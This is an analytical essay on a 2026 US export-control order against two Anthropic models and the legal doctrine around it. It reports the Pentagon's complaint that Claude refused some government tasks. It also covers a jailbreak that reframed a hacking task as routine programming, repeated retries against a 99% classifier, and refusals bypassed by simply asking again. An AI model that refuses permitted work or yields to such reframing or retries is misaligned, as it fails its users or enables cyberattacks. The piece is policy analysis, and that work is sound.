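Secrecy also makes it hard to tell the framework's effects from companies' own caution, so a staged launch is weak evidence that the government asked for one. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organizations in its own access program and then to paying customers, a sequence that resembles the June arrangement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to do more safety testing after concluding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's own "critical" threshold.

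The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has seen it. Conner also lists as uncertain whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. This matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release and might not get the next covered model that early.

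## The national-security case and the evidence it needs

Even if Commerce had the legal power to require a license for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it needed a good reason to use it. Officials feared that a hostile intelligence service would use the models to attack computer systems. It takes five premises to get from that fear to a license requirement:

1. The model can do things that hostile services would use. Tests against realistic targets, with the safeguards off, can establish what it can do. Whether those services want it is a question for intelligence agencies.
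2. Someone can get past its safeguards. The evidence would be a bypass that other testers can reproduce, along with how often it works.
3. The bypass gives an attacker more than other available tools do. Testers would have to run the same tasks on rival models, and then try harder tasks.
4. A license requirement would keep that gain from hostile services. This depends on how they get access to models and what they would use instead.
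5. No narrower step would do. Officials would have to say which alternatives they considered and why each would fail or take too long.

Section 744.22 of the regulations requires only an "unacceptable risk", not all of this, but the argument fails if any premise is false. A dangerous bypass is no reason to restrict an American model if a Chinese service can download the same capability at home. An official who is 80% sure of each premise, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 33% sure of all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That may still justify acting if the possible harm is very large.

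### The government's case

Officials started from a report by Amazon's researchers that, according to Axios, described how they had jailbroken the model and reached parts of Mythos that pose a national security threat. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown and had little obvious reason to exaggerate. The calls from at least five other companies added to the alarm, but Axios did not report what they had found or whether they had tested the model.

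David Sacks gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found the jailbreak and that, as Fortune (2026) reported, officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In passages Rozenshtein quotes, Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware reports that he said the bypassed safeguards separated Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. If so, the researchers had bypassed the main safeguard that made Fable 5 safe to sell. Sacks also said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

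Anthropic warned at launch that it probably could not rule out jailbreaks, which helps this case. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. In answer to the charge that the government had singled out one company, an official told Axios that other models did not surpass the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first harden its own national-security systems.

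A US official said the NSA and CAISI had both judged Anthropic's early changes to the safeguards insufficient. On June 27, Axios reported that the NSA and the Pentagon had still not approved Fable 5's return, although other agencies had decided it was safe. The NSA probably knows better than any outside tester what foreign services can already do, so its caution deserves some weight. But it has not published its tests or reasons, and both reports are about lifting the order, so they reveal little about what the agency knew on June 12.

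Officials could also argue for acting before they had all the facts. A foreign service that got a working exploit out of Fable 5 during a week of testing would keep it, whereas Anthropic could switch the model back on. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shutdown costs $50 million a day and a serious attack on a power grid would cost $10 billion. Taking the model down for a day is then worthwhile if leaving it up that day would add more than a 0.5% chance of such an attack. That threshold is low, and a reasonable official might have thought on the evening of June 12 that the risk was above it.

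This argument depends on how much the bypass increases the chance of a successful attack. An attack that would have succeeded with some other model doesn't count, so the argument still needs the premise that the bypass gave attackers something new. The estimate should also change as testers learn more, and a shutdown creates some risk itself because defenders lose the model too. For these reasons, the argument is a good one for a pause of a few days but much weaker for an order that lasts "until further notice".

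### What the models could do, in June and in December

Anthropic could hardly deny that its model had dangerous abilities, since it had described them at launch. There was also outside evidence. Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks, or "ranges", that Britain's AI Security Institute then used to test hacking ability.

It is less clear whether Anthropic was alone. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of those ranges, and that the institute concluded the recent gains were not limited to one model family. The security experts who wrote to Lutnick in June (about 100, by Kahn's count) argued that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's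 own description of Mythos 5. Both could be roughly right if Mythos 5 was the best model but others were close behind. A range that two models complete can't show how far apart they are.

There was less public evidence that hostile services would use such a model. Lutnick cited the risk but no incident. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. By late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But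 the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and in explaining the rise the agency emphasized cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to hosted ones. This shows that attackers want AI, but it is not evidence that military intelligence services were seeking Fable 5.

The evidence on capability is far stronger now than it was in June. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much better defended simulated network. The institute spent five months building it and, unlike in its earlier ranges, did not plant a way in.

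Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation OpenAI released in July, failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

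Irregular, a private testing company, found a smaller but still large jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In the tests reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which include challenges on real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "elite" category.

The Zero Energy result has limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, the NCSC, which had reviewed the range's design, titled its 2026 publication on the advance *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

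None of this shows that officials were right about Fable 5. The institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI. But an official who wanted to restrict a leading model today could cite a published government test to support the capability premise. In June, much of the case came from the developer's own description of its product. The stakes of a bypass have also risen. The safeguards were off in the December tests, so the results indicate that a *complete* bypass of GPT-6.2 Astra could let an attacker break into a hardened network for less than $200.

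### What the Amazon researchers got past

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do a security task by presenting it as ordinary programming work, and nobody disputes that this bypass worked. Amazon told Axios that it does not share the details of its discussions with governments, so outsiders know the report mainly through Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it.

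Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that it had seen the technique used to identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". In its June 30 post, it said that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement did not mention this code, which is more worrying than a list of bugs, though one demonstration is far from a cyber weapon.

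Anthropic's explanation depends on how it sets its classifiers. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets past the block on requests in the margin, or sometimes on ambiguous ones. A narrow but harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies the Amazon bypass as minor, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description.

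Anthropic's pre-launch testing gives some support to its view. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private companies and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. (CyberScoop reports 1,000 hours.) These failed attempts are only moderately reassuring, and Amazon had a bypass of some kind within two days of the launch. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks. This wouldn't stop a spy's first successful attempt, but it might stop later ones.

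Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its original and its improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase, and the US official said CAISI had found the company's early changes inadequate. Both accounts can be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a weakness that testers want fixed. Anthropic gave no figures from CAISI's tests, so readers can't tell how much the agency's praise covers.

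The bypass is irrelevant to Mythos 5, because its users already had the model without the cybersecurity blocks. The only possible concern was who those users were, and officials did have that concern about the South Korean telecommunications company. Justifying it requires different evidence, such as an actual link between a partner and a foreign military service, which the Amazon report couldn't provide.

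### Whether the bypass gave attackers anything new

Anthropic's most important evidence is a comparison with other models. The company reports that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Anthropic then tested eight models on the one exploit demonstration, and all eight reproduced it. Five were Anthropic's own older or smaller models, down to Claude Haiku 4.5. The others were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

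Anthropic ran these tests on its own product during a dispute with its regulator, and its post doesn't include the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. But the post names the models, so a false claim would have been easy to catch. Amazon and the government both had the report and could have repeated the comparison in an afternoon.

After reading the report, Moussouris reached a similar conclusion and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She has advised the government on cybersecurity and worked at Microsoft, so her opinion is informed, but it is based on reading the report rather than testing, and Anthropic chose her. The experts' letter is weaker evidence about this particular bypass. Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that the signers were convinced the controls were not worth the damage to defense "whatever the paper says".

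The comparison shows that other models can do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's demonstration, but the demonstration used code with known flaws. A spy would look for flaws nobody has reported. Kahn explains that Fable 5 had to find the flaws to do what the researchers asked, so an attacker might use the same approach to look for new ones. If Fable 5 is better than GPT-5.5 at finding new flaws, the bypass might be more useful on difficult code than it was in the demonstration.

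Testers could measure how much the bypass adds by running it and the other models on the same large set of programs with unpublished flaws and counting what each finds. Anthropic says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but neither it nor the government has published such a count. Anthropic has publicly shown that the demonstrated gain was about zero, but there is no public evidence of how large the gain could have been.

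Some critics suspected that officials were acting more against the company than against the risk. Senator Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. A bad motive would be a reason to want the evidence rather than take officials' word, though it wouldn't make their claims false.

### Scoring the jailbreak

On June 30 Anthropic proposed a jailbreak severity scale that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Two of its criteria cover what the attacker gets and two cover how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Anthropic did not publish scores for the Amazon bypass, so the last column is an estimate based on the public accounts.

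| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools can do | Very low in the demonstration, unknown on harder code |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks | Low: it opened up one kind of task, though a useful one for almost any software |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try with little skilled effort | Medium: the request was simple, but the researchers processed the output by hand |
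| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | High since the press described it on June 15 |

Anthropic has not said how to combine the four scores, and the result depends on the method. Suppose each runs from 0 to 3 and the bypass gets 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding them gives 6 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives 0. Multiplying seems more accurate, because a bypass that gives people only what they already have is not dangerous, however easy or well known it is. Sacks's phrase "operability of a cyber weapon" suggests a 3 for both gain and breadth, which would make the product 54 out of 81. The disagreement between Anthropic and the government is almost entirely about those two scores.

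The scale also fits ordinary criminals better than the military intelligence services that Lutnick cited. A service with hundreds of skilled staff can use a difficult jailbreak and may find one that never appears online. For that kind of attacker, capability gain and breadth should count for more.

### Foreign availability and the missing checkpoint

Even if the bypass offered a real gain, a license requirement would protect people only if hostile services couldn't get the same gain elsewhere. They could get what Amazon demonstrated from Kimi K2.7, which did it too, and American export rules can't keep a Chinese company's model from a Chinese service.

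The evidence is different for Mythos-level ability. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

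If the new gap holds, open models would match a closed model from June 2026 between October 2026 and January 2027. The institute warns against assuming it will, because its results don't show whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Still, the estimate roughly suggests that a control might delay a hostile service by months, but probably not by years.

The institute thinks a gap of a few months before open models catch up gives defenders time to prepare, and the record pace of patching over the summer suggests that they can use it. Once open models catch up, they present few obstacles to attackers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's tasks, but the testers got past this just by asking again. A long run on a simulated network cost them an estimated $1.19 with that model, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. This makes the months before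 then more valuable. But defenders need the best models to use that time well, and the June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from them.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number and visit the site where it is supposed to be. But a hosted model has no inventory to count, its users can disguise their location with cheap software, and an American can pass its answers on to a foreigner.

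Much of this is right, but the general claim is too strong. Export rules have long covered software and technical information, which people can send by email. Access to a hosted model can also be cut off at the provider's servers, as the shutdown of June 12 showed, while most exported goods have no such point of control. Lutnick's letter did not address Americans who forward answers, but sending controlled information abroad could itself be an export.

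R Street's argument is much stronger against a selective control. Checks on users' status are least effective against a skilled intelligence service, and the illegal resellers that the NCSC described exist to get around such checks. The June order avoided this problem only because Anthropic shut out all its users.

R Street also objects that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. Officials would answer that GPT-5.5 was below the Mythos bar. That would be a good reply if the bypass had exposed abilities above the bar. But if it exposed only what GPT-5.5 could already do, a hostile intelligence service could use GPT-5.5 instead, so restricting only the other model made no difference.

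### Whether something narrower would have worked

The obvious narrower step was to fix the bypass. Moussouris opposed tighter guardrails because they get in defenders' way, and she had written in her review that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Anthropic largely fixed it with a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so she was right that tighter guardrails hinder legitimate work.

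A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts is less secure if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring might notice someone who tries 100 times. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not variations someone might think of later.

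The government's case is stronger because the classifier did not exist on June 12. Anthropic built it over the following two weeks, and until it was ready, the choice was to leave the bypass open or restrict the model in some way. Officials regarded their calls to Amodei as the milder step, and those calls had failed by Friday afternoon. Anthropic replies that the officials had given it only verbal evidence.

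Even so, Commerce could have written a narrower order that night. It could have exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, limited the order to Fable 5, or set it to expire after a week unless testers confirmed the danger. None of these changes would have left the Amazon bypass open to a foreign service. For Mythos 5, Commerce could have asked Anthropic to suspend any partner Commerce suspected, as the company had already done with its South Korean partner.

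## What courts ask of a national-security decision

If Anthropic had asked a judge to lift the June 12 order, the judge might never have examined the evidence about the Amazon bypass. Congress exempted export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so how much proof the government must offer depends heavily on which legal claims a plaintiff can still bring.

### What section 4821 takes away

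The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs most federal agencies. It requires them to publish proposed rules and take comments, and it lets people harmed by a decision ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency can lose on that ground if it ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. The court bases its ruling on the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it acted.

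Section 4821 of ECRA provides that functions exercised under the Act "shall not be subject to" the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review (Civic Source, *50 U.S.C. § 4821*). The comment period in section 4817 still applies because it is part of ECRA itself. The Freedom of Information Act also still applies because the exemption does not cover it, although ECRA separately lets officials withhold much licensing information.

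Under one of the two exceptions in section 4821, a company gets a formal hearing before BIS can fine it. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to persuade a court that answering prompts was an export. Anthropic might therefore have got a fuller hearing on that question by defying Lutnick's letter than by challenging it, but few companies would risk their executives going to prison.

Congress has sometimes restricted judicial review more than it did in section 4821. Section 3252 of Title 10, a procurement statute that figures in one of the Anthropic cases below, bars review "in any Federal court" when the Defense Department limits disclosure of its decision, though Lawfare suggested that the bar might protect only the choice to withhold information. Section 4821 names only the APA, so a plaintiff can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the agency acted *ultra vires*,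 beyond the power Congress gave it.

### The spinning mill in Xinjiang

The leading case on *ultra vires* claims under ECRA concerns Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company. Commerce put it on the Entity List in 2020 because officials had concluded that it used forced labor by members of Muslim minorities. The list names foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. Changji disputed the finding and sued.

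The company's legal argument was respectable. ECRA tells Commerce to list foreign persons who threaten the United States under a policy paragraph about weapons, terrorism, hostile militaries and critical infrastructure, but human rights appear in a different paragraph. Judge Gregory Katsas (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, nevertheless found that the company was unlikely to succeed. A plaintiff has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading is not enough, and courts give officials extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

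Katsas relied on a catch-all clause that lets Commerce take any other action necessary to carry out ECRA, unless the law prohibits it. Lutnick could use the same clause. ECRA does not expressly forbid a license requirement for a hosted model, and its definition of "export" begins with "includes", so it could cover things it does not name.

The ruling would also have barred many of the arguments against the June 12 order. Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an *ultra vires* claim. The best reasons for thinking that hosted access is not an export come from BIS's regulations and guidance, such as the exclusion of object code and the cloud-computing opinions. The objection that a worldwide order does not concern "specific exports" also rests on a regulation.

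The facts behind the decision would have mattered even less. Changji complained that Commerce had not given the "specific and articulable facts" its own rule required, and Katsas answered that courts should not "flyspeck" an agency's findings in this kind of review. A judge who followed Katsas would not have asked whether Kimi K2.7 could do what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers.

The Remote Access Security Act would not have helped much either. Changji had cited a pending bill that would have added human rights to the paragraph the company relied on. Katsas replied that the bill might simply settle the dispute, and that an unenacted bill can't create a clear command.

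Anthropic's best statutory claim would have been that Commerce skipped the interagency process in section 4817, which looks like a violation of a specific command. Commerce could have answered that Lutnick also cited section 744.22, and that skipping the steps for using one power doesn't make it unlawful to use another. The claim is plausible, but it would probably have failed, because such claims rarely succeed.

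### Whether Loper Bright lowers the bar

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means. Katsas had described *ultra vires* review as even more deferential than *Chevron*, so overturning *Chevron* might seem to help a company challenging an export control.

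*Loper Bright* probably doesn't help challengers much. The justices based it on section 706 of the APA, which tells courts to decide all relevant questions of law, but section 4821 makes section 706 inapplicable to ECRA. The *ultra vires* test also predates *Chevron*, going back to a 1958 labor case. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court reaffirmed that the test is narrow and quoted the same line comparing such claims to a Hail Mary pass.

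A plaintiff would have an argument, though, because the Court also drew on the older principle that interpreting the law is a judge's job. Giving officials extra deference about what a statute means is hard to reconcile with that principle. A judge could now more easily conclude that Commerce had misread "export", but the plaintiff would still have to show that the misreading was extreme.

### Xiaomi and TikTok

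The outcome can be very different when the APA applies. In January 2021 the Defense Department listed Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have forced American investors to sell their shares. In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras read the department's file and found that the listing rested mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G and AI and on a state award its founder had won for contributing to Chinese socialism.

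Judge Contreras found the Defense Department's evidence against Xiaomi unpersuasive, because ordinary consumer electronics increasingly used 5G and AI, and hundreds of other entrepreneurs had won the same award as Xiaomi's founder. He accepted that courts defer on national security, but he doubted that the interest here was weighty, partly because the department had not used this power for nearly two decades. In March 2021 he blocked the designation. If Commerce had acted on the same file under ECRA, Xiaomi would have had no comparable way to challenge the evidence.

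In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court heard a free-speech challenge to a 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. This test requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

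The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against TikTok, which the government defended as a way to keep China from collecting data on the app's 170 million American users. TikTok objected that nobody had shown that China was doing so. The Court held that the government could act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, without waiting for the harm to occur. It relied only on the public record, although the government had filed classified evidence in the lower court.

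This standard would suit Commerce fairly well, because the fear that hostile intelligence services would use Fable 5 is also a prediction. But a prediction has to start from evidence. The TikTok case had a long public record of the app's data collection, Chinese law and failed negotiations, and Congress had acted on the danger. Lutnick's letter gave no facts, so government lawyers would have had to build their case from the Amazon report and Anthropic's description of its model.

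### Two rulings on the Pentagon and Anthropic

In two 2026 decisions about Anthropic, judges differed widely on nearly the same facts. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to permit its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it.

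The department issued formal designations under two statutes. According to its brief, Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in Washington because they rested on separate legal authority (Anthropic, 2026).

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on August 27. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record "slim". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, set out the entire rationale in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it can't reach a model running on the department's systems. The government then emphasized a different danger, that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update.

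Lin found no basis for suspecting sabotage, and the department's behavior was inconsistent with that suspicion. Three days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to provide its services because they were essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had certified that no less intrusive measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

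On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Katsas, who had also written the Changji opinion, found "ample support" for it. He relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Those restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and a dispute about an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

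The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Under section 3252, the statute in the California case, the risk is that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, which are unlike openly insisting on contract terms. Under section 4713 of Title 41, the statute in the Washington case, "any person" can pose the risk, and it is enough that the person may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use. An American company that openly trains its model to refuse some work fits that language more easily.

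But the judges also read the events differently. Lin noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had complained of refusals, had been using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Katsas considered such episodes legitimate grounds for doubt. He asked whether the department had reason to worry, while Lin also asked whether it had actually acted because of that worry.

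That difference matters most for free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She cited Trump's post about a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth's complaint about "arrogance", and passages in Michael's memo about hostility in the press. The D.C. Circuit found that the company lost its place in the supply chain for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin reviewed broader measures, including the order to contractors, which the government conceded had no statutory basis.

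The courts also disagreed about the timing of notice. Katsas was satisfied that the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then let the company contest them. Section 4713 allows notice to come later when an urgent national-security interest requires it. Lin saw no urgency, and she thought earlier notice would have let Anthropic correct the mistake about its access to deployed models. She cited an August ruling in which the D.C. Circuit itself had found that a vague appeal to national security did not justify denying advance notice to Hesai, a Chinese company the Pentagon had labeled a military company.

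The war with Iran also affected the Washington case. In April the D.C. Circuit called Anthropic's petition "novel and difficult" but refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference in how the department obtains vital AI during a conflict.

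Lin's critics think she gave that concern too little weight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with her that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review, but argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to stop buying Claude. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said the department could do so without a designation that damages the company's reputation (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

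Commerce would have been in a better position in June than the Pentagon was in February, even before a judge like Lin. She accepted that real urgency can justify acting first, as when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. A working jailbreak on a public model is much closer to that than a contract dispute. Lutnick's letter contained no insults and was directed at two named products rather than the company as a whole. Anthropic could have pointed to the administration's earlier hostility, but the public evidence of retaliation is much weaker for the June order.

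Anthropic would also have had fewer procedural errors to challenge. Both procurement statutes require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 744.22 does not, so Lutnick couldn't have violated it by failing to consider a narrower order.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June 12 order on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Anthropic did not sue. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes Legion as a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and has some Canadian developers working from Canada. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) calls the company itself Canadian. Either way, Legion had a clearer injury than most American customers, because the order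 itself barred unlicensed access by developers in Canada.

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement in the meantime. It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which helps to show harm, but a private contract doesn't usually stop the government from regulating what the contract covers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists three statutes under which Legion said the government had exceeded its authority.

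**ECRA.** Legion argued that using a model over the internet is not a release of the model's technology, so Commerce had no export to license. This is a strong reading of the regulations, but under the Changji ruling Legion would have had to show a clear statutory prohibition.

Section 4821 is an obstacle to the APA claim because it exempts functions exercised under ECRA from APA review. Legion could have replied that issuing an order ECRA doesn't authorize is not a function exercised under ECRA. But then any plaintiff could avoid the exemption by alleging that Commerce had broken the statute, and Katsas treated Changji's allegations of that kind as barred from APA review.

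**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA)** is the legal basis for most American sanctions, but it doesn't let the President restrict "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. Lutnick did not cite IEEPA, and the Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as a limit that the EAR lack. However, under section 4813(b) of ECRA, Commerce may not use ECRA to control items that IEEPA's exemptions protect. That section is about the closest Legion could get to the clear prohibition that Katsas demanded. In 2020, federal judges relied on the informational-materials exemption to block Commerce's first attempt to ban TikTok.

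Commerce would have had good answers to the IEEPA claim. The exemption leaves out some materials that are subject to national-security export controls, and the Treasury Department has long applied it only to works that already exist. Fable 5's answers do not exist until a user requests them. The model itself does exist, but a judge might hesitate to extend an exemption that covers films to software that can find and exploit security flaws.

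Legion sued, asking the court to cancel the order and issue an injunction. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, on June 30. No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims, or on whether the withdrawal made them moot by leaving no live dispute to decide.

Still, a defendant can't always end a case by stopping what it was doing. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and said it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for the same conduct. Legion could have made a similar argument, because officials had said that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and in July Kessler presented the episode as a lesson for other laboratories. Courts also sometimes hear disputes that are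 likely to recur but always end too quickly for a ruling, and 18 days leaves a court very little time to rule.

The government would have replied that it had acted on one flaw in one model, that Anthropic had since fixed the flaw, and that any new order would rest on new facts. Whether the case was moot is a close question, and a judge who didn't want to rule on a novel export-control theory could reasonably have dismissed it on that ground.

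### The encryption cases

Section 4821 doesn't block constitutional claims, such as the old argument that export licenses for software violate the right to free speech. In the 1990s the government required a license to send many encryption programs abroad, including by posting them on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written.

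In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so making Bernstein get permission before publishing was a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. Under the licensing rules, officials could refuse a license on broad national-security grounds and had no firm final deadline, and applicants could not go to court. Commerce's export orders today are exempt from ordinary court review, which protects them from APA claims but could count against them in a free-speech case.

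But *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, which vacated the panel's ruling. The government then loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before the full court had ruled.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department told him he could export his printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a license for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and nearby states, held that the First Amendment protects source code. But because code also makes computers do things, the judges called for intermediate scrutiny, the test the Supreme Court later applied to TikTok. They sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed.

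These cases would most help a developer who wanted to publish a model, but published weights are already outside the EAR. The Harvard Law Review interprets that exclusion as reflecting free-speech values. Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells access to them, whereas Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish source code. Weights also look less like speech than source code does, since people can't read them.

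The model's answers are a better candidate for First Amendment protection because many are plain English, but it is less clear whose speech they are. Anthropic trains the model but doesn't write or approve each answer, and in a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Users could instead claim a right to receive information, which doesn't require an answer to have a human author. People living in the United States can invoke the First Amendment, but foreigners abroad generally can't, so a Canadian engineer in Seattle would be a better plaintiff than her colleague in Toronto.

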